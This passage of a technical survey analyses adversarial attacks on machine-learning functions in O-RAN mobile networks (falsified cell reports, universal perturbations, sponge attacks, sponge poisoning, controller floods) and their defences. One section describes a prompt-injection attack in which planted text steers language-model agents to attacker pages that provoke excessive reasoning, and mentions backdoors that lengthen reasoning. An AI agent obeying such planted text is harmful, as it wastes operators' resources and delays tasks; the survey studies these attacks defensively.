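When only cell 5 gave false reports, it served 2.5 times as many devices as before. The paper reports this as "248.5% greater", but the increase is 148%. Nearly all of the added devices came from cell 6. When cells 1 and 5 both gave false reports, together they served half of all devices, up from about a quarter.

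The attack clearly takes business from a neighbour, but it is less clear that it harms subscribers. In the first honest run, cell 5 was the emptiest and cell 6 the fullest, so the attack spread the load more evenly, raising the Jain index of the six averages from 0.79 to 0.84. An operator watching only the balance between cells would see an improvement. Aizikovich and colleagues argue that the devices that moved get worse service than they would have had elsewhere, but they report only the number of devices per cell.

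The attack probably depends little on learning, since the same false reports would work against a fixed rule that sent devices to the cell with the best reported throughput. Because the forecast is a weighted sum, a cell could probably also raise its forecast by crudely exaggerating its throughput, and the surrogate mainly helps to keep the changes small. Aizikovich and colleagues tested neither the fixed rule nor crude exaggeration. The older method of choosing the cell with the strongest received signal relies on the device's measurements, so a cell's false reports about itself would not affect the choice. But that method ignores how busy each cell is, which is a large part of what steering is meant to take into account.

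### Detecting a lying cell

Aizikovich and colleagues also built a detector that, like those for slice hopping, learns to reproduce honest measurements and flags any it reproduces badly. For each cell, one neural network compresses the recent measurements into a short code. A second network reconstructs the measurements from this code and the average of the other cells' codes. Including the other cells helps because excellent service reported for one cell should fit the conditions around it.

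The detector caught every attack in the tests, with an accuracy of 99.2% and an F1 score of 0.978. The best of three simpler methods reached an F1 score of 0.884. The detector performed worse when it had learned from less honest data. With only the first of four portions, its accuracy was 87.3%, and about one alarm in five was false. A newly installed cell would presumably have this problem for a while.

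Judging by the final scores, about 1% of honest reports set off an alarm. That rate is tolerable in the test set, where nearly a fifth of the reports are malicious, but if only one report in a thousand were malicious, false alarms would outnumber real ones by about ten to one. Requiring several suspicious reports in a row removed the false alarms in the tests but caused the detector to miss some attacks. The tests used the same simulated network as the training, and the attacker did not try to evade the detector.

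### A malicious application beside the steering model

A cell can falsify only its own reports, whereas an xApp with write access to the shared database could falsify those of every cell. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* describes this threat in a traffic-steering system made up of one rApp and five xApps. The xApp that predicts throughput reads its inputs from the database, so a malicious xApp could make a congested cell look empty or a good one look unusable. It could also keep a chosen subscriber on a bad cell. In addition, the controller does not authenticate the sender of the routing tables that determine where xApps send messages, so an attacker could use a false table to redirect a prediction request to a fake xApp.

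The paper gives no measurements of these attacks. It also assumes that the malicious xApp can send control commands to base stations. An xApp with that power could hand devices over directly, so it would need to deceive a model only to hide who was responsible.

Some evidence of the possible damage comes from an attack on a different kind of steering model. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2024), whose work Aizikovich and colleagues summarise, attacked a reinforcement-learning model by altering device measurements. Deliberately designed changes reduced coverage rates by up to 50%, compared with up to 25% for jamming. Adversarial training made the model more robust.

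### Switching off busy cells

Many sites have one *coverage cell* that reaches a wide area and several *capacity cells* that add throughput at busy times. An energy-saving model turns the capacity cells off when they are not needed. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) attacked one such model, an rApp built on a small neural network. It takes as input the share of resource blocks in use in a coverage cell, its two capacity cells and their neighbours. Each of its six possible outputs turns the first capacity cell, the second or both either on or off.

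The attacker is another application on the platform. It can see the victim's inputs and decisions and can alter the inputs, but it doesn't know the model's structure. First it trains several surrogates on the recorded inputs and decisions. All but the simplest agreed with the victim more than 99% of the time. It then uses a surrogate to compute a *universal perturbation*, a single list of changes $u$ that misleads the model when added to almost any input $x$. If $C(x)$ is the model's decision and $t$ the decision the attacker wants, the aim is

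$$C(x+u) = t \ \text{ for most } x, \qquad \|u\| \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the size of the changes. The algorithm works through the recorded inputs one at a time. If the current $u$ fails on an input, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would succeed, adds it to $u$, and trims $u$ back to the limit. It repeats this until $u$ works on the desired share of inputs.

Gajjar and colleagues trained and tested on 40 days of data from a city's mobile network, recorded every 15 minutes. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, attacks using the best surrogate produced the attacker's chosen decision in 69% of cases and some wrong decision in 90%. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, these rates were 15% and 25%.

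If the inputs run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker report a cell that uses 80% of its blocks as using 30%. A simple threshold rule would also turn off a cell that appeared to be 30% full. The study does not compare the model with a fixed rule, so the high success rates may mostly reflect false data that would mislead any controller. Small changes are a better test of weaknesses specific to the model, and the attack usually failed when it was limited to them.

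Gajjar and colleagues measured the effect on service in a commercial emulator with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack turned off two capacity cells at peak time. The users of those cells moved to the coverage cell, which already had users, and throughput dropped suddenly. The paper shows the drop in a chart but doesn't give its size.

An attacker could also do the opposite and keep idle cells switched on. Gajjar and colleagues mention overprovisioning as a possible aim but did not test it, so the extra electricity use has not been measured. At worst, this attack would cancel the rApp's energy savings. Turning off busy cells is worse, because it leaves subscribers with less capacity than they would have had without the rApp.

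A fixed safeguard could prevent much of this. Before turning off a cell on command, the base station could check its own count of connected devices and refuse if the cell was busy. It could also turn capacity cells back on when the coverage cell filled up. An attacker who had altered only the controller's database could not influence either decision. Gajjar and colleagues did not test such a safeguard.

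### Perturbations prepared in advance

An attacker can also compute a separate perturbation for each input, which is usually more effective for the same $\epsilon$ but takes time. Gajjar and colleagues measured the delay on an xApp that classifies interference from *spectrograms*, images of radio signals over time. The fastest method took 1.4 seconds per image with one surrogate and 4 seconds with another, but the near-real-time RIC has to finish its loop within a second. The attacker would have missed 64.5% of the images with the first surrogate and 87.5% with the second. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because the attacker computes it beforehand and only has to add it to each new image.

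Deadlines matter much less for the energy-saving rApp, which makes decisions over minutes or hours. A faster attack is still useful there because it can cover more cells in the same time. A slower, iterative method took almost 30 minutes to attack 500 samples, or about 3.6 seconds each. At that speed, an attacker could handle about 250 samples in one 15-minute interval, too few for a network with thousands of cells. Better hardware would shorten all these times.

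### Wasted capacity from a missed jammer

The interference xApp detects whether a jammer is disturbing the uplink. If it finds one, the base station adapts its transmission rate to the conditions; otherwise, the base station uses a fixed rate. An attacker who hides the interference from the xApp therefore keeps the base station at a fixed rate that the jammed link can't support, which wastes blocks on failed transmissions.

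In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for the version that uses spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the version that uses performance measurements. Gajjar and colleagues attacked the spectrogram version without this knowledge, using universal perturbations. Perturbations made with their best surrogate model left accuracy at 98.8% with $\epsilon = 0.1$ but reduced it to 37.3% with $\epsilon = 0.5$. An attacker without inside knowledge can therefore succeed, but needs much larger perturbations if it prepares them in advance.

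In an over-the-air test with one device and a jammer, the attack by Gajjar and colleagues raised the error rate and reduced throughput. Much of the damage is due to the xApp's design, which lets a classifier determine whether the base station adapts its rate. If the base station always adapted its rate, as in ordinary link adaptation, the jammer would still do harm, but misleading the classifier would not add to it.

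The two studies disagree about defences. Chiejina and colleagues favour *distillation*, in which a second network learns from the softened outputs of a first. This makes it harder for an attacker to calculate which small change would alter a decision. Distillation restored accuracy to 96% for the spectrogram version and 98.3% for the other, and outperformed adversarial training. But Gajjar and colleagues found adversarial training stronger. Their attack overcame distillation with only slightly larger changes, probably because the attacker calculates them on a surrogate without distillation.

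Adversarial training did not stop their attack either. They added 10,500 altered images to 1,500 ordinary ones, and the attack still succeeded once the changes were large enough. For the energy-saving rApp, adversarial training worked better overall than distillation, although distillation did better against small changes. The defender's altered training examples came from the same type of surrogate that the attacker used, so a defender who guessed the wrong type might do worse.

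### Power beyond the limit

In *massive MIMO*, a base station uses many antennas to send separate beams to several devices in the same resource block. The station has to divide its limited power among the beams. An optimisation program can find a good division, but it needs measurements of every device's channel and may be too slow for moving devices. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to predict the division from the devices' positions alone.

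Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation*, attacked two such networks. In their simulation, four base stations with 100 antennas each serve five devices per cell. A neural network receives the two coordinates of all 20 devices and predicts the power for each of the five devices in one cell. The correct solution maximises the product of the devices' signal qualities, subject to

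$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} \rho_k \le P_{\max} = 500\ \text{mW}$$

where $\rho_k$ is the power for device $k$. An output is *infeasible* if the five powers add up to more than 500 mW. The neural network has only learned the limit from examples, so nothing forces it to comply.

The attacker knows the model and all the positions, and shifts the reported positions to increase the predicted total. The table compares the strongest attack with random shifts of the same size. Maximal-ratio and M-MMSE are two ways of aiming the beams, and M-MMSE also suppresses interference between cells. The large network has about 202,000 parameters and the small one about 7,000.

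| Network and beam method | Largest shift per device | Infeasible, random shift | Infeasible, designed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, maximal-ratio | 42 cm | 2% | 46% |
| Small, maximal-ratio | 57 cm | 5% | 67% |
| Large, maximal-ratio | 14 cm | 4% | 47% |
| Large, maximal-ratio | 28 cm | 9% | 85% |
| Small, M-MMSE | 28 cm | 7% | 63% |
| Large, M-MMSE | 28 cm | 8% | 90% |

The abstract gives the maximum as 86%, but the text reports 90% for one network. As with the centimetre shifts that Apruzzese and colleagues discuss, learning is clearly responsible, because a conventional optimiser would stay within the limit for any input. An equal split of 100 mW per device would also always be feasible. The larger network predicted the correct powers more accurately but was more vulnerable.

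The attack was much weaker without access to the model. Manoj and colleagues computed shifts on the small network and applied them to the large one. With maximal-ratio beams and shifts of up to 57 cm, up to 59% of outputs were infeasible, compared with 22% for random shifts. With M-MMSE beams, the computed shifts did no better than random ones.

The 22% for random shifts is a problem even without an attacker, because satellite positioning is typically wrong by up to a couple of metres, several times the shifts in these tests. An operator who fed this network ordinary position data would probably see many infeasible outputs.

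### Enforcing the limit

Manoj and colleagues describe an infeasible output as a collapse of the system, but a base station could correct it with one line of arithmetic:

$$\rho'_k = \rho_k \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{P_{\max}}{\sum_i \rho_i}\right)$$

Suppose the network assigns 200, 150, 100, 100 and 50 mW, which total 600 mW. The correction multiplies each value by 5/6, which gives about 167, 125, 83, 83 and 42 mW. The total is now 500 mW and the devices keep their relative shares. The correction would remove every infeasible output in the table above.

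However, the shares may be wrong, and an attacker can also aim for a total that is too low. Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2022), in *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning*, considered an attacker who tries to reduce the network's total spectral efficiency. Shifts of up to 71 cm reduced the median from a little over 50 bit/s/Hz to about 45, or roughly 10%. Rescaling the powers to the correct total recovered only part of the loss.

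The 10% loss is a better measure of the harm to users than the 86% of infeasible outputs, because an output counts as infeasible even if it exceeds the power limit by a single milliwatt. A 10% loss is substantial for such small changes in position, but it is far from a collapse, and this attacker had complete knowledge of the model.

The follow-up also tested adversarial training, which replaces the usual training problem with

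$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, \rho)$$

The inner step looks for the shift $\eta$ in the positions $x$ that causes the largest error $\mathcal{L}$ relative to the correct powers $\rho$, with no coordinate moving by more than $\epsilon$. The outer step adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error. Together with rescaling, this training cut the loss from about 5 bit/s/Hz to about 1 against the simpler of the two attacks that Manoj and colleagues tried. They saw no drop in performance on honest inputs. The training also made the network less sensitive to random position errors, which is useful even without an attack.

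The result is more encouraging than the one for the interference xApp, partly because the attacker here has to keep the shifts within ordinary positioning error, so the defender knows roughly what to train for. The attack on the xApp has no such limit, because it comes from an application that can write any values to a database.

### Access assumed and access permitted

O-RAN's rules are stricter than a reader might infer from some of these attacks. According to Gajjar and colleagues, an application must have a certificate signed by an authority the operator trusts, and its software package must pass an integrity check. The near-real-time RIC must authenticate an xApp before giving it access to the shared database. Further rules limit what each application can read and write, based on its role or attributes. The non-real-time RIC applies similar controls to rApps.

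Under these rules, an application may well have permission to read the measurements that another application uses. If it can also read that application's decisions, it could train a surrogate without breaking any rule. But it should not be able to overwrite the measurements, which all the attacks on the energy-saving and interference models require. Gajjar and colleagues therefore assume that the operator has granted too many privileges or that the attacker has found another flaw. A malicious third-party rApp would need neither if the operator used it to clean and combine measurements for other rApps, because that work involves altering data.

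In practice, the controls may be weaker than those in the specification. Chiejina and colleagues describe an open-source controller whose database interface lets xApps read, write and modify stored data. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* cites a study by O-RAN's own security group that found databases without authentication or authorisation. Gajjar and colleagues add that most controllers do not monitor what an application does after admitting it, so malicious code that stays dormant during the checks could start working later.

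An attacker with write access could simply report every busy cell as empty, without needing a surrogate model or a computed perturbation. The more elaborate attack is worth the effort only if someone checks the data for implausible values.

The attack on power allocation assumes that the attacker has a complete copy of the model and controls the reported positions of all 20 devices, which is more than any of these rules would allow. An attacker could falsify the positions by spoofing satellite signals near the devices, but doing this with centimetre accuracy for 20 moving devices would be very hard. An intruder in the position database could easily change the positions, and would then count as an insider.

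A cell needs no extra permission to report false measurements, because steering already requires it to report measurements. A secure connection does not make these reports true, and the same applies to a device's channel reports. To check the cell's reports, the operator needs evidence that the cell does not control, such as the throughput devices measure after moving to it.

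## Inputs that make a model slow or power-hungry

A *sponge attack* raises the time or electricity a model needs to reach a decision, rather than changing the decision itself. The measurements described here come from models that process images, text and sensor signals, not from models that control radio networks, so their relevance to mobile networks is an inference.

### When the input affects the cost

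Each layer of a dense neural network of fixed size multiplies its inputs by stored weights and adds up the results. An ordinary processor does the same number of multiplications whatever the inputs are, so a false channel report takes no longer to process than a true one. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) conclude in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* that such networks are hard to attack with inputs meant to make them slow or power-hungry. They cite other researchers who tried to slow down an object detector. A single reusable disturbance did not increase the network's own computation, so those researchers slowed the later step that removes overlapping boxes.

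Some systems do less work for some inputs than for others, so the time and energy they use depend on the input. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) sorts the published attacks by the kind of system they exploit.

Some accelerator chips skip multiplications by zero. Many networks produce plenty of zeros because they use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The share of nonzero values is called the *activation density*, and an input that raises it lets the chip skip fewer multiplications.

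An *early-exit* network can stop partway through if its confidence in an answer is already high. An attacker can design inputs that keep this confidence low and so pass through every layer. A *spiking* network sends short pulses between its neurons, and chips built for such networks use nearly all their energy to handle these pulses.

Energy use and delay vary far more from input to input in language models than in other models. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites a finding that a language model's energy use and delay are proportional to the length of its output.

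The models for energy saving and power allocation discussed above are small neural networks with inputs and outputs of fixed size, so a sponge attack could probably do little to slow them or raise their power use on an ordinary processor. They may even be safer in this respect than the conventional programs they replace, since an optimisation program that repeats its calculation until the answer is good enough can take longer on some inputs than on others.

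### A few slow requests in a queue

Suppose a server receives 400 requests a second for a model's decisions, and each takes 2 ms. The server is then busy for 800 ms of every second, or 80% of the time. If an attacker makes a tenth of the requests cost five times as much, the mean time per request becomes

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2.8\ \text{ms}$$

The server now receives 1,120 ms of work every second, which is 112% of its capacity, so the queue grows without limit.

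The near-real-time RIC's deadlines range from 10 ms to 1 s, and the backlog in the example grows by 120 ms every second. After a tenth of a second, a new request waits about 12 ms, which is too long for a 10 ms loop. After a little over eight seconds, a new request waits 1 s and is too late for any near-real-time loop. The nine-tenths of requests that the attacker did not touch wait as long as the others. If the attack lasts a minute and the server discards nothing, the queue takes another 36 seconds to clear.

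Deadlines can fail well before the server is overloaded. If requests arrive at random at rate $r$ and a single server handles them in order, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{r\,E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $S$ is the time one request takes and $\rho$ is the share of time the server is busy. Without an attack, $W$ is 4 ms. If one request in 20 takes 10 ms, the server is busy 96% of the time and the queue does not grow forever, but the average wait is 44 ms.

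The attacker in the first case needs to send 40 slow requests a second. Creating the same load with ordinary requests would take 200 a second, which a rate limit would be more likely to stop.

An attacker who can influence fewer requests must slow each one more to overload the server. If $p$ is the share of affected requests and $k$ is how many times as long they take, the load rises from $\rho$ to $\rho\,[1 + p(k-1)]$. A server at 80% load reaches full capacity if every request takes 25% longer, if a tenth take 3.5 times as long, or if one in a hundred takes 26 times as long.

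### Crafted inputs for language and vision models

An attacker who can choose or alter a model's input looks for an input $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\ C(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer to the ordinary input $x$, and $C$ is a measure of cost such as activation density or output length. The condition keeps the answer the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

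*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of inputs that make a model slow or power-hungry. The attack maximises the time or energy the model uses, with no other condition. Its main method is a genetic algorithm, which tries many inputs, keeps the tenth that use the most time or energy, and combines and alters these to make the next batch. An attacker who can measure how long each answer takes can run the algorithm without knowing the model's internals.

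The table shows how many times more energy and time some of Shumailov and colleagues' language tasks needed with attack inputs than with ordinary text of the same length. They measured both on a graphics processor (GPU), and the attacker knew the model.

| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 15 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5 | 26.6 | 20.6 |
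| English to French | 15 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| English to German | 15 | 1.6 | 27.8 | 24.2 |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.8 | 26.4 | 22.9 |

The attack affected the translation models most when it made them write long outputs. Unfamiliar text also breaks into more tokens. In one of the paper's examples, a rare 16-letter word takes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with one typing error. Even random text therefore takes more processing than ordinary text, and for some tasks an attacker could do considerable damage without optimising the input.

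Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's commercial translation service, without inside information about it. Inputs of only 50 characters raised its response time from 1 ms to as much as 6 seconds. They could not measure the service's energy use. They made about 200,000 queries and reported the problem to Microsoft.

An outsider to a mobile network would rarely get that many timed answers. When Shumailov and colleagues prepared sponge inputs on one translation model and used them on others without any feedback, the inputs raised resource use by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.3. In the queue example, an attacker who controlled a tenth of the requests would fall just short of overloading the server, although many decisions would still be late.

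Image classifiers used only 1–3% more energy on crafted images than on natural ones in a simulation of a chip that skips operations on zeros, and the difference was too small to observe reliably on a GPU. Even if every request took 3% longer, the server in the example would be busy 82% of the time instead of 80%.

*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) explains why nearly uniform images can make an image classifier use more energy. The classifier first looks for small patterns such as edges. An evenly coloured image contains none, so the results are all close to zero. A normalisation step then tends to shift them slightly upwards, which makes many of them positive, and the ReLU function leaves positive values unchanged. In one classifier, the activation density (the share of non-zero values) after the ReLU steps was 59%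 for ordinary photographs and 71% for nearly uniform images. An attacker can generate such images in almost no time, and they also worked on other classifiers. Müller and Quiring measured activation density but not energy use.

The interference xApp also classifies images, specifically spectrograms. If it ran on a zero-skipping chip and behaved like these classifiers, the spectrogram of a quiet channel might require the most computation, and quiet channels occur without any attacker. The extra computation would probably be small.

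An application on the same controller could deliver sponge inputs through the shared database. The malicious xApp in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023) uses this route to make a model give wrong answers. An ordinary subscriber has much less influence because a device's reports usually have a fixed format, which prevents the subscriber from making the model's input longer.

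### Models that are expensive from the start

In *sponge poisoning*, the attacker interferes with training so that the model is slow or power-hungry on every input. After that, the attacker no longer needs access to the model or its inputs. A supplier that trains models for an operator could do this.

Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, change the training objective to

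$$\min_w \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(x,y,w) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x,w)$$

The first term is the usual one and trains the weights $w$ to give the right answer $y$ for each example $x$ in the training set $D$. The second rewards high activation density on a subset $P$ that the attacker controls, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the attack. Density is measured by

$$E(x,w) = \sum_j \frac{\phi_j^2}{\phi_j^2 + \sigma}$$

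where $\phi_j$ is the value of one neuron and $\sigma$ is a very small constant. Each neuron adds almost 1 if its value is clearly different from zero and nothing if it is zero. The attack therefore makes many neurons slightly active, which is enough to stop the chip from skipping them and need not disturb the answers.

Cinà and colleagues poisoned two kinds of image classifier on three image datasets. They calculated, using Shumailov and colleagues' chip simulator, that the attack raised energy use by 12% to 57%. In the worst case, a large network trained on faces, the chip's zero-skipping normally saved 37% of the energy but less than 2% after the attack. Accuracy fell by at most about 2.5 percentage points and sometimes rose.

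If processing time rose as much as energy, a 57% increase would overload the server in the queue example. However, the simulator does not give reliable times, so the slowdown is an inference. A dense network on a processor that does not skip zeros should be unaffected.

Cinà and colleagues argue that the attack also suits *federated learning*, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. In a mobile network, the participants could be phones or base stations. They base this argument on results in which altering 5% of the training updates did about as much damage as altering 15%. But the training algorithm they describe applies updates one after another, whereas a federated server usually averages those from many participants. Averaging might dilute the attack, and the server might reject unusual updates.

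A victim can repair a poisoned model by reversing the sign of the second term and continuing to train it. This brought the energy use of the two face classifiers below that of the clean models. For a large traffic-sign classifier, it removed only a small part of the added energy use and reduced accuracy by about three points. Cinà and colleagues found that a good repair takes as long as training a new model, which the victim in their scenario lacks the resources to do. An operator with its own training hardware could train a replacement instead.

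*Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) applies a similar training objective to models that process sensor data. As a defence, it proposes pruning, which removes parts of a network that contribute little.

### Battery tests on two phones

In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran poisoned image classifiers on two phone chips, in tests lasting up to about 40 minutes each. On the newer chip, a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, the clean model used 16% of the battery, and the poisoned versions used 17%, 20% and 21% as the attack grew stronger. On the older Snapdragon 845, consumption rose from 16% to 18% or 19%, which they consider inconclusive. They suggest the newer chip is more vulnerable because it has a more advanced accelerator.

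Their logs of current, voltage and running time make this result doubtful. Multiplying the averages of these three measurements gives only about 2% more energy for the strongest attack on the newer chip, where the battery gauge showed a rise of nearly a third. For a second classifier on the same chip, the gauge showed a quarter more consumption, but the logged values imply about 1% less. The tables give a single figure for each setting, so they do not show how much the results would vary across repeated tests.

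The attack did not slow the phone down either. The most strongly poisoned version of the first classifier finished about 9% sooner than the clean one over most of the test. Faster battery drain would still count as unfair resource use, because the phone's owner loses the battery life, but these tests do not establish how much faster the battery drains.

### Spiking networks and reusable disturbances

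Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three spiking networks that recognise handwritten digits, spoken digits and gestures. The attacker knows the network and flips individual events in its input. The attacker either computes a separate set of flips for each input or computes one fixed mask beforehand and applies it to everything the sensor records.

Separate flips multiplied the number of operations triggered by pulses by 1.5 to 2.6, while the fixed mask multiplied it by 1.09 to 1.24. Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated the table's figures for energy per inference on Intel's Loihi 1 chip by multiplying the number of operations by a published figure of 23.6 picojoules each. They did not measure energy use on the chip, and their estimates leave out its constant power draw.

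| Task | No attack | Separate flips | Fixed mask | Accuracy lost with fixed mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.40 mJ | 5.06 mJ | 4.04 mJ | 8.0 points |
| Spoken digits | 0.059 mJ | 0.093 mJ | 0.073 mJ | 10.4 points |
| Gestures | 8.98 mJ | 22.22 mJ | 9.79 mJ | 5.6 points |

The stronger attack is hard to use because finding the flips for one gesture took about four minutes on a data-centre GPU, while the recording lasts less than 1.5 seconds. The attacks on the interference xApp had the same problem.

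The fixed mask needs almost no computing power once it is in place, and a compromised sensor driver or a fixed light in front of a camera could supply it. But it also makes the network less accurate, so an operator who checks accuracy might notice. Its effect on the battery is small. Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimate that, at one gesture per second, it would waste about 7 watt-hours a year, less than half the battery capacity of the newer phone in the previous tests.

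### Agents that reason for too long

A language-model *agent* plans a task in several steps and uses tools such as web pages or databases. Agents are beginning to appear in network management, as in Vivo's trial of Ericsson's agentic rApp. A model that only writes an rApp's code, as in the AT&T project, is less exposed to these attacks, because the finished rApp may not need a language model to run.

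Many recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they may do this even for simple sums such as 2 + 3. The survey describes attackers who lengthen the reasoning with backdoors planted in training, misleading material in the documents a model retrieves, or inputs designed to keep the model from stopping.

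*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack from single answers to whole tasks. Planted text first leads the agent to a page the attacker controls. The page contains a hard problem, tailored to the agent's current task, and instructions that encourage long reasoning. The agent keeps both in its history and rereads them at every later step, so one visit can slow the rest of the task. The attacker wants the agent to finish correctly, because an error might end the task early and save the victim money.

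In tests with shopping, email and operating-system agents, the attack produced up to ten times as many reasoning tokens and made tasks take at least ten times as long, with almost no loss of accuracy. These agents do not manage networks, but a network agent would be vulnerable in the same way if it read text that outsiders could influence, such as customer complaints or a supplier's web page.

The damage would depend on the agent's job. An agent that normally diagnoses a fault in 30 seconds would take five minutes, which could prolong an outage. The same delay would be tolerable for a weekly coverage report. The slowdown would not directly affect the near-real-time loop, because 30 seconds is already far too slow for it. The operator would also pay for the extra tokens, much as it pays for unneeded servers in a yo-yo attack.

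### Limits on time, output and cost

The simplest defence is a time limit. Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring how much time or energy ordinary inputs use before a model enters service, setting a threshold, and returning an error for inputs that exceed it. In the queue example, a limit of 3 ms would reduce the mean time per request to 2.1 ms and the server's load to 84%.

The cell still needs a decision when the model exceeds its time limit, so the base station could keep its previous setting or use a fixed rule, which should also have a known maximum running time. An attacker who can alter an honest device's inputs could still force that device onto the fallback, but all other devices would get their decisions on time. The limit must also allow enough time for honest inputs that are difficult to process.

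Shumailov and colleagues point out that limiting the number of requests does not stop a sponge attack, because the attacker makes each request take more computation instead of sending more requests. An operator could instead limit each application's total computing time. This would contain an application that sends computationally heavy requests itself, but not one that plants measurements that take a lot of computation to process in a shared database, because the time would count against the application that reads them.

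For language models, the operator can cap the length of each output. For an agent, the operator also needs to cap the tokens, tool calls and elapsed time for the whole task, because the attack by Li and colleagues spreads the extra reasoning over many steps. Li and colleagues considered such budgets, along with filters for irrelevant material and monitoring during the task, but concluded that these measures do not fully stop the attack, particularly when it adds only a little work at a time. If a budget allows three times the usual number of tokens so that the agent can solve hard problems, an attacker can triple the tokens used on an easy one.

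A stricter approach is to provide enough capacity for the input that needs the most computation. For a network with early exits, this means assuming that every input passes through all the layers, and for a language model, that every input and output has the maximum permitted length. If the worst case in the queue example is 10 ms, 400 requests a second could require 4 seconds of work per second. The operator would then need five servers instead of one to keep each server 80% busy.

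Zero-skipping hardware needs much less spare capacity to handle the worst case. Shumailov and colleagues calculated the range of values each neuron could take over all permitted images and counted the neurons that could ever be active. In seven image classifiers, this upper limit on density was only 3–16% above the average for natural images. The limit holds only for the weights used, so the operator would have to recalculate it after every retraining.

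Sponge poisoning changes the weights, so the operator has to check each new model before using it. An accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the attack. Measuring time and energy on the intended hardware is more useful, but Cinà and colleagues show that normal energy use varies widely between models, which makes it hard to predict for a new one. They add that an attacker who knows the customer's energy limit can choose $\lambda$ to stay just below it. The limit would still cap the harm, and an operator whose power supply and servers were planned for it would not run short.

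## Overloading the platform that runs the models

An attacker can stop a learned function by overloading the platform that runs its model, without misleading the model or giving it inputs that take extra computation. The model needs recent measurements, a working connection to the base station and processor time, all of which it shares with other applications. If one application monopolizes these resources, decisions for the rest arrive late or not at all.

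### From one measurement to one decision

When an xApp steers traffic between cells, work can pile up at every step. *Programmable and Customized Intelligence for Traffic Steering in 5G Networks* (2022) describes how such an xApp gets its data, and *Managing O-RAN Networks* (Santos, Huff and colleagues, 2024) describes the messaging inside the controller.

1. The xApp asks for certain measurements, and the platform passes this subscription to the base station. Each subscription takes up memory and processor time there.
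2. The base station sends its measurements to the controller, where a termination service receives them. If reports arrive faster than the service can process them, they queue.
3. A message router carries data between the controller's components and the xApps. They all use the same router, so one application that sends too many messages can delay everyone else's.
4. One service stores the raw reports in a database, and another combines them into a time series for each device. The database can run out of memory, and the time series can fall behind.
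5. The xApp fetches the series and runs its model, often on processors that other xApps also use.
6. The decision travels back to the base station. Some controllers first pass it through a conflict manager, which reconciles contradictory decisions from different xApps and can become a bottleneck itself.

A fixed rule running as an xApp would depend on the same messaging path. How easily that path becomes overloaded varies between products. Polese and colleagues point out that the O-RAN specifications list what the messaging system must do but don't prescribe a technology, so a weakness in one controller may be absent from another.

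### Subscription floods

Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration in *VOTA*, a paper about sharing laboratory equipment. They ran an open-source 5G base station with FlexRIC, an open-source near-real-time RIC, and had a malicious xApp flood the base station with subscription requests. The base station ran out of resources and crashed, and the connected device's throughput collapsed in both directions. The paper reports that overwhelming the base station can take "on the order of a few seconds" but gives no exact time to failure.

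The controller, the core network and the base station all ran in one software container on eight processor cores. In a commercial network they would normally run on separate machines, so the flood and the radio software would share fewer resources. The flood could still exhaust the part of the base station that handles subscriptions.

A second base station on the same computer kept working normally. It had its own cores and frequency band, and the malicious xApp did not target it. This shows that separate cores can contain the side effects of a crash, but not that they protect the base station under attack.

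*StormShield* (Giustini, Lacava and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other attacks on the subscription mechanism. One degraded service by flooding the controller with requests that looked legitimate. The other crashed the controller's termination service with malformed requests. That crash comes from a software fault rather than an overload, so it needs a different repair.

None of these attacks depends on a learned model, and their link to learning is indirect. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* gives two examples for traffic steering. A flood of subscriptions at the message router can stop the genuine steering xApps from subscribing to the data they need. A malicious xApp can also issue many steering requests that contradict the genuine ones, so that the conflict manager keeps re-evaluating decisions and uses up shared resources. The paper does not measure either effect.

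Similar attacks are possible in the slower controller. Riggio (2026), in *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface*, describes an rApp that floods the policy engine with worthless or conflicting policies. In the open-source reference platform, the policy service checks each policy's format and whether its values fall within set ranges, but it does not compare the policy with the rApp's past behaviour. A flood of well-formed policies would therefore pass this check. Riggio analysed the design but did not test how many policies the engine can handle.

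### The cost of collecting data

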